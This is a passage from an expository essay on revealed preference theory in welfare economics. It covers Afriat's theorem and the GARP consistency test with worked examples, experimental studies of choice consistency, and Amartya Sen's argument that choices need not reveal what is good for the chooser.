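The second premise is about what goes on in a person's mind. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) cites a proof that choices can be orderly even when that premise is false. Someone who goes down a checklist of features, eliminating the options that lack each one in turn, will satisfy the weak axiom. An economist can then write down a utility function that this person appears to maximise, although the person may never have weighed one option against another.

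As for the third, a woman who does all the shopping for her elderly father might always buy what he would like best. Her purchases would satisfy the strong axiom, but they would reveal her father's ranking of the goods. People also act from duty or principle, and Amartya Sen later made this the centre of his criticism.

Bernheim also gives an example in which someone chooses consistently, knows all the facts and wants to benefit herself, yet her choices reveal nothing about which outcome is best for her. She has to decide whether to split a sum of money equally with a partner or keep it all, and she would feel guilty about keeping it. Her well-being is

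f(what she gets) − α × (g of the fairest option available − g of the option she picks),

where f measures how much she enjoys an outcome, g measures how fair it is, and α is the strength of her guilt. Say the sum is $10, f is the number of dollars she receives, g is 1 for the equal split and 0 for keeping everything, and α is 20. Splitting gives her 5. Keeping everything gives her 10 − 20, or −10, so she splits. But if someone else imposed the unequal division, she would have had no fairer option to pick, so she would feel no guilt and her well-being would be 10.

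An official who copied her choice, hoping to do what was best for her, would therefore leave her with 5 when she could have had 10. Offering to let someone else decide may not help, because she would feel just as guilty about accepting. Her choices depend only on g, while her resulting well-being depends only on f. The example is contrived, and α has to be large for it to work in general, but it shows that a well-informed person's consistent choices need not reveal what is good for her.

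McFadden considers conditions that affect a person's pleasure or pain, and so her welfare, without changing what she buys. If her street became quieter and she slept better but bought the same things, a utility function that included the quiet would fit her purchases no better than one that ignored it.

### Contemporary doubts about "preferred" and "happier"

Economists of the period knew about these gaps. Ian Little, whose method for tracing an indifference curve had prompted Samuelson's, warned in a 1949 article that "prefer" can mean either to choose or to like better, and that his colleagues often confused the two. He thought that choosing A over B was far from conclusive evidence that someone liked A better. This matters a good deal for claims that the chooser is happier, though not for the theory of prices, which requires only the choices.

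Little nevertheless became one of the main architects of a welfare economics built on choice. In *A critique of welfare economics*, he showed that economists could base the welfare theory of the time directly on market choices, without the older utilitarian ideas about pleasure. He linked choice to welfare with an explicit value judgment, which Albert and Hahnel quote in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*: "It is a good thing that individuals should have what they want". No purchase could confirm or refute that judgment. Little also claimed that people themselves know best what they want, which may be truer of some purchases than of others.

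In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Murray Rothbard made the inference from choosing to liking that Little had questioned. He argued that if a man spends an hour at a concert rather than a film, we can deduce that the concert ranked higher on his scale of values, and he based his welfare analysis on such deductions.

Pigou doubted the other step, from liking something to being satisfied by it. He accepted that choosing one satisfaction over another indicates that the first is greater, but immediately corrected himself to say that the chooser expects it to be greater. People sometimes want things that disappoint them. Even when they are not disappointed, he argued, the strength of a desire need not be proportional to the satisfaction of fulfilling it. A shopper may be willing to pay twice as much for cigarettes as for a newspaper without getting twice as much satisfaction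 from them. This is a serious problem for consumer's surplus, which is based on how much she would pay.

### The case for deferring to choice

Economists who relied on choice had several good reasons. The oldest is that a person knows things about her own life that nobody else can. Bernheim observes that others can only make educated guesses about how she feels. The argument is strongest for matters of taste. A shopper learns from daily experience whether she enjoys coffee more than tea, but a ministry has no way to find out.

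Bernheim's other reason for deferring to people's own judgment comes from classical liberalism. A person's views about her life come first because it is her life, even if she is wrong. An adult who spends her savings on an unpromising restaurant may be making a mistake, but she has the right to make it.

In a 1912 passage that McFadden reprints, the American economist Frank Taussig grants that people buy foolishly and often buy things that harm them in the end, but says that "we must accept the consumer as the final judge". Albert and Hahnel challenge anyone who disagrees to name the person or group they would rather trust to define their preferences. An official who may overrule people's choices for the sake of their "real" welfare can defend almost any policy, including one that serves his own interests. Purchases give his critics evidence to check his claims against. This argument is weaker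 where the alternative to the consumer's judgment is a safety test that anyone can repeat, and it gives little support for relying on choices that advertisers have shaped.

Finally, shops and tax offices already record what people buy, whereas the main rival method requires asking people how happy they are. Bernheim reports pilot surveys in which people rated their happiness from 1 to 7. Very few rated their current happiness below 4, but many gave such ratings to earlier times in their lives, which suggests that people are reluctant to admit to being unhappy now. He also discusses patients with colostomies, who report being about as happy as everyone else but are often willing to pay large sums to reverse the operation. Bernheim thinks they have probably changed how they use the scale. Pigou's students suggest instead that the patients may have adapted and overestimate how much better they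 would feel after a reversal. The patients' willingness to pay can't be used to choose between these explanations, because the dispute is over whether to trust it.

McFadden points out that purchase data rarely show the same person choosing at a full range of prices and incomes, and that a person's past choices change their experience and therefore their later choices. Economists have often estimated demand from the combined data of many households, treating them as one representative consumer. This makes the data easier to use but weakens arguments that rely on each person's private knowledge.

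### Evidence of welfare or a rule for officials

Bernheim notes that choices may deserve respect because they are good proxies for well-being, because generally deferring to them leads to better government, or because choice matters in itself. On the first view, a choice is evidence about welfare, and better evidence can outweigh it. If the coffee drinker's doctor finds that coffee is causing her insomnia, an economist should lower his estimate of what the price cut was worth to her.

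Someone who defers for the other two reasons follows a rule, and the doctor's finding need not change what the rule requires. For example, a surgeon may be right to accept a patient's refusal of an operation even when she is quite sure he would be better off having it. Her respect for his decision is therefore not evidence that it was good for him.

Welfare economists have often defended their figures with a mixture of the two. Albert and Hahnel quote the economist Herb Gintis, who described the standard principle as acting "as if" it were good for individuals to have what they want and "as if" they knew best what that was. Officials can sensibly act on this principle even when it is not quite true, but it only justifies letting the shopper have her cheaper coffee. To say that the price cut improved her life by $24, an economist has to treat her choices as evidence of her welfare, and then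 the tonic, the checklist and the guilty conscience all count against the estimate.

Deference also gives officials no guidance when people's choices conflict, as when a new road benefits commuters and harms the families who live beside it. Harberger's answer was to add up everyone's gains and losses in dollars. Pigou pointed out that a person can compare only her own satisfactions by choosing between them. A parent who chooses a treat for one son over a treat for another must already have judged which boy would enjoy his more. Pigou was willing to make such comparisons between large groups, because he thought that people who are alike in most ways that can be checked are probably also alike in how much satisfaction they get from the same things. He inferred that moving money from richer people to poorer ones generally increases satisfaction, a gain that Harberger's third postulate leaves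 out.

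## Testing consistency on real purchases, from Afriat in 1967 to today

Purchases alone can contradict only one of the premises that welfare economists add to the axioms, namely that coherent and stable preferences govern a person's judgments. Receipts can't show that a tonic is useless or that a daughter is shopping for her father, but a set of receipts can show that no single ranking fits all the purchases. The theorems of Houthakker and Uzawa don't provide a practical test because they concern complete demand functions, whereas the data on a real shopper are a finite, often short, list of prices and purchases.

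Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, worked out when utility maximisation can explain a list of observed purchases. A journal published the discussion paper in 1967. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, credit him with the first necessary and sufficient conditions for this. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, then showed economists how to test purchase data, recover preferences from them and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility.

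### The generalized axiom

Houthakker's strong axiom is slightly too strict for real data. Suppose bread costs $2 a loaf and milk $1 a pint. A shopper with $30 buys 10 loaves and 10 pints one week, and 9 loaves and 12 pints the next. Both baskets cost $30, so she could have bought either one in either week. Her choices violate the strong axiom, but she may like the two baskets equally.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, allows for this. Afriat had already discussed the condition, and Varian named it. A reversal violates GARP only if the basket the shopper passed over was strictly cheaper than the one she bought. If she liked the cheaper basket at least as well, she could have bought it and spent the money left over on more goods.

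Write pᵢ for the prices on occasion i and xᵢ for the bundle she bought then. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, describe the test in three steps:

1. Compare every pair of bundles. If pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ, then xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to xⱼ.
2. Join these comparisons into chains. If a chain of any length runs from xᵢ to xⱼ, then xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ.
3. Look for a strict reversal. If xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, but xᵢ was cheaper than xⱼ on the day she bought xⱼ, the data violate GARP.

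The fruit shopper who bought apples, then pears, then plums fails the consistency test at the third step. Her choices imply that she prefers apples to pears and pears to plums, but on Wednesday she paid $10 for plums when apples cost $9.

### Afriat's theorem

According to Afriat's theorem, a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains it. A utility function explains the purchases if, each time, no bundle the consumer could have afforded has higher utility than the one she bought. The function must also be one under which a small change can always improve a bundle. Without some such condition, a function that assigned every bundle the same number would explain any purchases, as Chambers and Echenique (2025) point out in *Empirical welfare economics*.

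The theorem also provides a way to find the function. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when there are numbers Uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ, one of each for every occasion, such that for every pair of occasions i and j:

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ).

Here Uᵢ is the utility of the bundle she bought on occasion i, and pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) is how much more bundle j would have cost her on that occasion, which is negative if bundle j was cheaper. The number λᵢ converts dollars into utility, and economists interpret it as the value to her of one more dollar on occasion i. If bundle j would have cost $2 more, its utility can exceed Uᵢ by at most 2λᵢ, and if it would have cost $2 less, its utility must be at least 2λᵢ below Uᵢ.

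Consider again the shopper whose real income rose between two years. In the first year she spent $30, and her later basket would have cost $2 more. In the later year she spent $52, and her first basket would have cost $2 less. The two inequalities are:

U₂ ≤ U₁ + 2λ₁

U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂

One solution is U₁ = 0, U₂ = 2 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. To get the utility of any other bundle x, we calculate Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ) for each occasion and take the smallest result. For this shopper, the utility of a basket is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

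- its cost at first-year prices, minus 30
- its cost at later prices, minus 50

This function gives the first basket 0 and the later one 2. No basket she could afford with $30 in the first year gets more than 0, and none she could afford with $52 in the later year gets more than 2, so each purchase maximises the function within its year's budget.

For the fruit shopper, the inequalities have no solution. On each day she passed over a fruit that was $1 cheaper, so pears must have lower utility than apples by at least λ₁, plums lower than pears by at least λ₂, and apples lower than plums by at least λ₃. Together, these conditions would require apples to have lower utility than themselves.

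The inequalities are linear in the unknown numbers, so a computer can solve them quickly even for long lists of purchases. But the solution is rarely unique. For the bread and milk shopper, U₁ = 0, U₂ = 100, λ₁ = 50 and λ₂ = 1 also works. The two solutions fit her purchases equally well but give different utilities to a basket of 16 loaves and no milk, which would have cost $32 in the first year and $48 in the later one. Its utility is −2 under the first solution, which puts it below the first-year basket, and 96 under the second, almost as high as the later basket's.

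Afriat's construction always gives a concave function, in which each extra unit of a good adds no more utility than the one before. Crawford and De Rock note that concavity has no testable implications here, because if any suitable utility function explains the purchases, a concave one does too. Diminishing returns in the fitted function are therefore no evidence about whether the shopper valued her second loaf of bread less than her first.

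### How serious an inconsistency is

GARP is a strict test, so a shopper who slips once by a few cents fails it just as a shopper who chooses at random usually does. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index, which measures how far a set of choices is from passing. It works by shrinking every budget to a fraction e of its actual size. Bundle xᵢ now counts as directly revealed preferred to xⱼ only if

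e(pᵢ·xᵢ) ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ,

and a strict reversal likewise requires the rejected bundle to cost less than the shrunken budget. The index is the highest value of e at which no violation remains.

The fruit shopper spent $10 each day and each day rejected a fruit that cost $9. If e is 0.95, each budget shrinks to $9.50, which still covers the rejected fruit with 50 cents to spare, so the cycle remains. If e is 0.9, each budget shrinks to $9. Each rejected fruit then costs the whole budget, so she could like all three fruits equally. The violation disappears, and her index is 0.9.

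Economists usually interpret the missing 0.1 as waste. On Monday she paid $10 for apples, although her other choices suggest she prefers pears, which cost $9. She could have bought the pears and kept a dollar.

The index for a cycle depends only on the choice where the shopper could have saved the smallest share of her spending. If Monday's pears had cost $9.90, her index would have risen to 0.99, even though her other two choices were no more consistent than before. Crawford and De Rock describe an alternative measure based on how much a trader could make by repeatedly buying goods from her and selling them back at a profit. In the original example, he could make $1 at each of the three steps, or 10% of the $30 she spent. With pears at $9.90, he could still make $2.10, or 7%.

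Either figure gives a useful idea of the size of an inconsistency, but "waste" is a slightly odd word for it. Money is wasted only if the shopper could have used it for something she wanted more, and purchases that form a cycle do not show what that was.

### Children choosing snacks

Recent experiments avoid the problem of changing tastes by asking people to make all their choices in one sitting. The experimenters then carry out one of those choices, picked at random, so participants have a reason to take every choice seriously.

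In *GARP for Kids* (2001), Harbaugh, Krause and Berry reported an experiment of this kind with schoolchildren in Eugene, Oregon, and undergraduates at the local university. Each participant received an 11-page packet, with each page listing three to seven combinations of bags of potato chips and boxes of fruit juice that would all have cost the same at some set of prices. Participants had 30 seconds a page to circle the combination they liked best, then went through the packet again and could change their answers. The experimenters picked one page, offered a last chance to change that answer, and gave the participant the chosen snacks.

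For comparison, the researchers simulated 10,000 sets of random choices, picking each combination as often as the participants had picked it.

| | Number | Average violations, out of 11 | Share with no violations | Average efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders, about 7 years old | 31 | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders, about 11 | 42 | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates, about 21 | 55 | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
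| Random choices | 10,000 | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

Even the seven-year-olds were far more consistent than chance, and consistency improved markedly by age eleven but hardly at all after that. Mathematics scores had no statistically significant relation to consistency among the sixth graders, but 37 scores could easily be too few to detect one. A third of the undergraduates still made inconsistent choices about chips and juice.

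Harder tests produce more failures. Harbaugh and colleagues cite an experiment in which Reinhard Sippel gave 42 students ten budgets to divide among eight goods, and 24 of the students violated GARP. The shares of seven-year-olds and students who count as rational in the table therefore depend on the set of choices they were given.

### Dutch households and their wealth

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, applied the method to a much broader group, 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 decisions online, each time choosing a position on a budget line to divide points between two accounts. The accounts' prices varied from one decision to the next. At the end, the computer picked one decision at random, selected one of the two accounts with equal probability, and paid 25 euro cents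 for every point in it. Participants could put equal numbers of points in both accounts for a safe return, or gamble by putting more in the cheaper one.

The efficiency index averaged 0.881, so the average participant's budgets had to shrink by about 12% before the contradictions disappeared. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version, even though their test, with 50 budgets, was harder to pass. In the Dutch sample, the average was higher among people with high incomes and more education, and lower among older people. The largest gap, 5.1 percentage points, was between young and old.

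Choi and colleagues then compared the index with household wealth, using the score of whoever mainly handled the family's finances. In their main estimate, based on 517 households, an increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 18% more wealth. The figure ranged from 15% to 19% across their specifications. These estimates hold income, education, occupation and family structure constant, and changed little when the researchers added further controls, including past income.

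This is the best evidence in this literature that consistency matters outside the laboratory. Wealth results from many decisions, so it is impressive that a short exercise with two accounts predicts it at all. But the estimate is imprecise, and it fell just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance when the researchers measured wealth in euros instead of logarithms. The study also can't rule out that wealthier people are more consistent because managing more money gives them practice at such decisions.

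Choi and colleagues interpret the index as measuring how good people's decisions are, but they accept that consistency is necessary for a good decision and not sufficient. Suppose a participant puts every point into the blue account in every round. His choices maximise the number of blue points, so his index is a perfect 1. But on some budget lines he gets 50 blue points when he could have had 100 red ones. Either account is equally likely to pay out, so he gives up half his possible winnings without improving his chance of winning.

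To detect this kind of mistake, the researchers combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the two accounts were swapped. A participant who cares only about money should treat the two versions alike. The average index for the combined data fell to 0.733. Only 29 people almost always chose the same end of the line, so most of the drop came from less extreme choices that favoured the more expensive account.

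### When a pass means little

Whether people can fail a test depends on the budgets they face. Suppose the fruit shopper has $10 on Monday, when apples cost $1 and pears $2, and $10 on Friday, when the prices are reversed. Her two budget lines cross where she buys equal amounts of each fruit, which means spending two thirds of her money on the more expensive one. She contradicts herself only if she spends more than two thirds on pears on Monday and more than two thirds on apples on Friday. If she has no preferences and picks a point on each line at random, the chance of this is one third times one third, or one in nine, so she would pass the test eight times out of nine.

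If the budget lines don't cross, no shopper can fail the consistency test. If the bread and milk shopper's income had risen to $70 instead of $52, any bundle that used all of it would have been too expensive for her in the first year, so no purchase in the later year could have contradicted the earlier one. Harbaugh and colleagues make a similar complaint about studies of ordinary household spending, in which prices vary little and the data usually group goods into broad categories.

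Researchers usually measure this problem with a method Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987. They simulate random purchases on the budgets people actually faced and count how many violate GARP. In the test with chips and juice, only 2% of the random choices passed, so a child's pass is real evidence of consistency. Reinhard Selten's measure is the share of people who pass minus the share of all possible choices that would pass. If 95% of households pass a test that 93% of possible choices would also pass, the score is only 0.02, and the high pass rate is almost no evidence of consistency.

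Hardly anyone shops at random, so although random choice is a convenient alternative to rationality, a slightly inconsistent shopper is a more realistic one. In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) ask how many purchases an observer needs to detect such a shopper's inconsistency. They compare a shopper who passes a consistency test on ten grocery trips to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing.

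The argument assumes that a consumer's demand is smooth, so that a small change in prices or income changes what she buys by only a limited amount. If an observer sees her choices at enough randomly selected budgets, any smooth demand function that fits those choices must be close to her true one. If her true demand is more than a distance ε from every rational demand function, then with high probability no rational function will fit the data, and the test will reject rationality.

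The number of purchases that guarantees this grows very fast as ε shrinks. With four goods, Gauthier and colleagues' general bound rises more than a hundredfold when ε halves. That bound covers the worst case, and the number grew much more slowly in their simulations. They started from consistent demands for four goods and added small violations of symmetry, the property that linked the effects of tea and coffee prices. Halving the size of the violation raised the number of purchases needed for a 90% chance of detection by only a little over a third. But prices in the simulations varied more than they usually do in real data, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may not know how smooth demand is. Their results are more useful for showing why a pass on a few receipts means little than for working out exactly how many receipts to collect.

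Failing the test can be misleading too. Household surveys typically record what a family bought but not who wanted it. Crawford and De Rock explain that two spouses can each have consistent preferences while their joint purchases fit no single ranking. Deb and colleagues point out that a test on grocery data alone assumes the shopper's ranking of groceries doesn't depend on what else she buys. If she cooks less in months when she eats out, her grocery purchases may look inconsistent even though her spending as a whole is consistent.

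### Welfare claims that every fitting function supports

Suppose a shopper passes the test, and accept for now that her preferences are the right standard for her welfare. Many utility functions will still fit her purchases, and they will give different rankings of bundles she never bought. Chambers and Echenique propose asserting only what holds for every increasing and concave utility function that fits.

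They prove that every such function ranks bundle x above bundle y exactly when x is a weighted average of bundles that her choices rank at least as high as y, with at least one ranked strictly higher. These rankings can run through chains of purchases, and a bundle that contains more of everything also ranks higher.

Let y be the bread and milk shopper's first-year basket of 10 loaves and 10 pints. Her later basket of 12 loaves and 8 pints ranks strictly higher. The basket halfway between them, 11 loaves and 9 pints, would have cost $31 in the first year, when she had $30, so her purchases don't directly show whether she prefers it to y. But it is an average of y and a better basket, so every increasing and concave function that fits her purchases ranks it above y. An economist can therefore say that she would be better off with it than with y, by the standard of her own preferences. An economist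 can't conclude this about 16 loaves and no milk, because one of the two functions computed earlier ranked that basket above y and the other ranked it below.

The claim about the halfway basket depends heavily on concavity, which the economist assumes and no purchases can test. A shopper who disliked in-between baskets could have made the same two purchases and ranked the halfway basket below y. The assumption is reasonable here, since most people probably like some variety in their groceries.

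Chambers and Echenique extend the method to groups. A division of goods is Pareto efficient if no other division of the same goods would make someone better off and nobody worse off. One division beats another if, by the comparisons just described, it is at least as good for each person and strictly better for at least one. They show that a division is efficient under some utility functions that fit everyone's purchases if and only if no other division beats it. A policy that leads to a beaten division is therefore inefficient under every fitting function of the kind they allow, while a policy that leads to an unbeaten one may or may not be efficient.

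An example of theirs shows how little "may be" can mean. Ben has made several purchases of bread and milk, from which it follows that he would rather have a loaf and three pints than four pints, and would rather have three loaves and a pint than four loaves. Nobody has observed Ann buying anything. Consider two ways of dividing goods between them:

- Ben has four pints and Ann has one loaf. This is efficient only if Ann prefers a loaf to a pint, since otherwise they could swap one for the other, leaving Ben better off and Ann no worse off.
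- Ben has four loaves and Ann has one pint. By the same reasoning, this is efficient only if Ann prefers a pint to a loaf.

Each division passes the test because Ann might have either taste, but she can't have both, so the two divisions can't both be efficient. An official choosing between them would need to find out more about Ann, and further analysis of Ben's purchases wouldn't help.

### Maximising something

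Before settling on undergraduates, Harbaugh and colleagues tried their snack experiment on economics graduate students and faculty. These participants knew the theory and did not want to embarrass themselves. Most chose combinations at the ends of the lists, with as much as possible of one good, because they knew this would guarantee a pass. They explained afterwards that getting the snacks they preferred was secondary. Those who didn't use this strategy committed some violations.

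Someone who always took the most juice did so to look rational in front of colleagues, but an observer who saw only the choices would wrongly conclude that the person loved juice. The mistake isn't due to a flaw in Afriat's theorem, which guarantees only that some function fits the choices. The amount of juice is such a function, but the theorem doesn't identify what the chooser cared about.

Animals' choices can also conform to demand theory. Harbaugh and colleagues describe experiments in which rats and pigeons pressed levers for food. When the experimenters raised the price of one food and compensated the animals for the rise, 87% of the rats and 81% of the pigeons ate less of that food, as the law of compensated demand predicts.

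Passing a demanding consistency test is good evidence that a person's choices maximise something, but it doesn't show what. It might be her own enjoyment, her father's comfort or her reputation. Someone who gives money away by a consistent rule will pass as easily as someone who keeps it all.

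## Sen's objection that people choose for reasons other than their own good, 1973 to 1997

An observer can't learn from a consistency test why someone chose as she did. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher who won the Nobel prize in 1998, argued for more than two decades that economists cannot draw conclusions about welfare without considering people's reasons for choosing. People keep promises, follow rules of politeness and make sacrifices for causes, and these choices may reveal little about what is good for them.

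### Two prisoners who stay silent

Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, examined the claim that an observer can learn people's preferences from their behaviour without knowing anything about their minds. His main counterexample was the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. The police question two suspects in separate cells, and each must decide whether to confess. In a typical version, one of the suspects faces these sentences, and her partner faces the same ones:

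| | He stays silent | He confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 2 years | 20 years |
| She confesses | She goes free | 10 years |

Suppose each suspect wants only to spend as little time in prison as possible. Whatever one does, the other gets a shorter sentence by confessing. If both act on their preferences, both confess and serve ten years. If they instead follow a rule against informing on a partner, although neither cares what happens to the other, both stay silent and serve two years, which each prefers to the ten they would serve by acting on their preferences.

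An observer who inferred the prisoner's preferences from her behaviour would conclude that she would rather serve two years alongside her partner than go free while he serves twenty. That is true if she cares about him enough but false if she is merely following the rule, and her behaviour is the same in both cases. The observer therefore needs an assumption about her motive to infer her preference from her choice. The same problem arises outside prisons, because social codes often lead people to act as if they had preferences other than their real ones.

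An economist could reply that "preference" is simply a name for whatever ranking fits her choices, so her silence reveals a preference by definition. But the word "reveal" then becomes misleading. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a book chapter on this approach, reports Sen's argument that a person can reveal a preference only if there is some inner state for her behaviour to reveal, and that whether her behaviour expresses that state is an open question. The chapter develops this argument with the case of hidden motives.

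According to Cudd's *Commitment as Motivation*, Sen's most basic complaint was that revealed preference theory obscures the order of cause and effect. The chooser has the preference before making the choice from which the scientist infers it. For example, a collector at an auction may sit still for the first ten minutes because she wants the painting badly and hopes to hide it.

### Sympathy and commitment

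Four years later Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, named two motives that could keep a prisoner silent. Sympathy is concern for others that directly affects one's own welfare. Commitment, in its plainest form, is choosing an act one expects to be worse for oneself than another available act. Sen's example, which *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes, is a person who learns that others are being tortured. Her concern is sympathy if the knowledge makes her sick, and commitment if it doesn't make her feel worse off but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it.

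Suppose two women each give $100 to a campaign against torture. The first has been losing sleep over the victims and sleeps better after giving. The second sleeps soundly either way and would have enjoyed spending the money on a good dinner, but she gives because she thinks torture is wrong. For the first woman, the donation may well be the best use of $100 for her own life. For the second, inferring welfare from choice leads to a false conclusion, because the dinner would have been better for her. Sen therefore said that commitment drives "a wedge" between personal choice and personal welfare.

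He also told a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is annoyed and says he would have taken the small one if he had chosen first. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. The reply would be fair if the first boy's politeness came from sympathy, so that his friend's pleasure made up for losing the large apple. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken the small apple out of commitment to good manners, while still wanting the large one.

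Sen's definition of commitment depends on what the chooser expects. A man who buys a useless tonic is not acting from commitment, because he thinks it is good for him. Sen also allowed for cases in which duty and advantage coincide. A shopkeeper who gives correct change may benefit from his honesty, but he acts from commitment if he would have given correct change even without the benefit.

A sceptic who says that the second donor must be serving her own welfare, perhaps by avoiding guilt, needs evidence about her motives. Cudd considers a similar claim, that people keep promises because they want to appear trustworthy so that others will deal with them. This is sometimes true, but it also needs evidence. Suppose the donor could take a harmless pill that removed any guilt about keeping the money. She should prefer the pill to the donation if she gives only to avoid guilt, but not if she gives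 because torture is wrong, since the pill does nothing for the victims.

Commitment need not be admirable. Cudd notes that loyalty to a class, a community or a profession can lead people to sacrifice their own interests for a bad cause, and that oppressed people may act on the belief that they deserve second-class treatment. An economist who infers their welfare from their choices will get it wrong whether the cause is good or bad.

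### Two definitions of "preferred"

Economists can define "preferred" as "chosen" or as "better for the person, as she sees it", which is close to one ordinary use of the word. Sen had no objection to either definition by itself, but he charged that economists used both at once and then presented the result, that people choose what makes them better off, as a fact about people. That claim is empirical, so combining two definitions can't establish it, and the second donor is a counterexample.

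Little's complaint about "prefer" and Broome's about "utility" were similar. In *Rational Fools*, Sen calls the resulting doctrine "definitional egoism" because it makes everyone who chooses consistently an egoist by definition. He notes that it is sometimes called rational choice.

### Giving money away consistently

Andreoni and Miller's *Giving According to GARP* (2002) provides a good test of how much consistency has to do with self-interest. They recruited 176 students from economics courses and asked each to divide tokens with another, anonymous student. Each token was worth one to four points, at 10 cents a point, and its value could differ depending on who received it. Most students made eight decisions, and the 34 in the last session made eleven. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and paid both people accordingly.

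Changing the value of the tokens changes the price of generosity. If a token is worth one point to keep and two to pass, it costs 50 cents to give the other person a dollar. If the values are reversed, it costs $2. About 43% of the students followed one of three simple rules exactly. For 60 tokens, the rules lead to these payments:

| Rule | Tokens worth 1 point kept, 2 passed | Tokens worth 2 points kept, 1 passed | Students |
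|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | $6 for self, nothing for the other | $12 for self, nothing for the other | 40 |
| Make the payments equal | $4 each | $4 each | 25 |
| Make the total as large as possible | Nothing for self, $12 for the other | $12 for self, nothing for the other | 11 |

All three rules satisfy GARP because each maximises something: one's own payment, the smaller of the two payments, or their sum. An inconsistent student might pass 10 tokens when giving is cheap, which gets her $5 and the other person $2, and 50 when it is expensive, which gets her $2 and the other person $5. Each time she could have produced the other outcome with only 45 of her 60 tokens, so her choices violate GARP.

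Only 18 of the 176 students violated GARP, and for 14 of them an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed the violations. Just three had an efficiency index below 0.95. The test was reasonably demanding. When Andreoni and Miller simulated random choices, 78% violated the axioms on the eight budgets and 95% on the eleven, compared with about 9% and 15% among the students.

When a token was worth the same to both people, these students gave away 23% on average, and fewer than a quarter of them were perfectly selfish throughout. We therefore can't infer from their consistency that they were pursuing their own interests, at least if those interests are financial.

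Andreoni and Miller's introduction is a clear example of what Sen complained about, treating consistent choice as self-interested choice. They ask whether altruistic behaviour "is indeed self-interested", by which they mean whether a well-behaved preference ordering can express it. Their results are strong evidence that one can, but hardly evidence of self-interest, because two students can make the same choices on every budget for different reasons. One may equalise payments out of sympathy, because she enjoys the thought of the other person's $4. Another may do so out of commitment, because she thinks an equal split is fair, even though she wishes she could have kept the $6.

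Spiteful choices can also be consistent. In the last session, Andreoni and Miller also fixed how many tokens the student and another person would get, and let the student choose what each token was worth, from nothing to 10 cents. In one case the student had 10 tokens and the other person had 130, so at full value the student would get $1 and the other person $13. Eight of the 34 students reduced the value in at least one case, which lowered their own payment as well as the other person's. Four of those eight made choices that fit a consistent ranking of the payments.

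The exact figures may depend on how the experiments were run. Andreoni and Miller mention two experiments with a stricter, "double-blind" procedure for protecting anonymity, in which people gave away only 9% and 15% on average, so some of the generosity in ordinary experiments may be for show. The high pass rate may also be partly due to the small number of decisions. In *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game*, Engle-Warnick and Mishagina (2016) gave people 41 budgets, chosen to make violations easy to detect, and a substantial number of people violated GARP. Most of these people's choices would have been consistent if they had been responding to less extreme prices than the ones they faced. People's generosity may therefore be only roughly consistent, but this doesn't make consistency better evidence of self-interest.

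### The last apple

Up to this point Sen's argument concerns what follows from consistent choices. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further and denied that choices alone can show whether someone is consistent. The story of Erna and the last apple is a variant of his main example. In his version, a dinner guest faces two menus:

| What she can take | What she takes |
|---|---|
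| Nothing, or apple A | Nothing |
| Nothing, apple A, or apple B | Apple A |

The guest's first choice makes taking nothing directly revealed preferred to taking apple A, and her second does the reverse, so together they violate the weak axiom. But both choices make sense if she likes apples and wants to be polite.

Sen called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". The statements "there is an apple left" and "there is no apple left" contradict each other because they can't both be true. Taking nothing one evening and an apple the next are acts, not statements, so they conflict only in light of some aim. The guest made a mistake on the first evening if she wants only fruit, but she acted as she should if she also wants to be polite.

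The same reasoning applies to choices that satisfy the weak axiom. Suppose a guest who wants to be polite absent-mindedly takes an apple on both evenings. Her choices don't violate the axiom, but by her own standards she has made a mistake. An economist who didn't know her aims would count the polite guest as inconsistent and the absent-minded one as consistent.

Economists call a choice menu-dependent when a person's ranking of two options depends on what else is available. Politeness is one cause, and information is another. In a second example of Sen's, an acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she would rather go than stay at home. If he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home. She learns something about him from the extra option, and so about what tea with him would be like. These cases differ from choices that change with a default or some other frame, because the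 menu has changed and the chooser has a good reason to respond.

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen added cases in which it matters who makes the choice. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host told her to sit in the most comfortable chair, but she won't rush to take it herself, so she sits somewhere else. Sen thought she could still be maximising, provided her ranking covers how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. She ranks being given the best chair by the host first, sitting in an ordinary chair second, and grabbing the best chair last. An observer who recorded only where people sat would conclude that she prefers the ordinary chair.

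### Whether the last apple is a different option

Most economists would answer, as with Erna, that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different options. On this view, the guest has not reversed a preference or violated the weak axiom.

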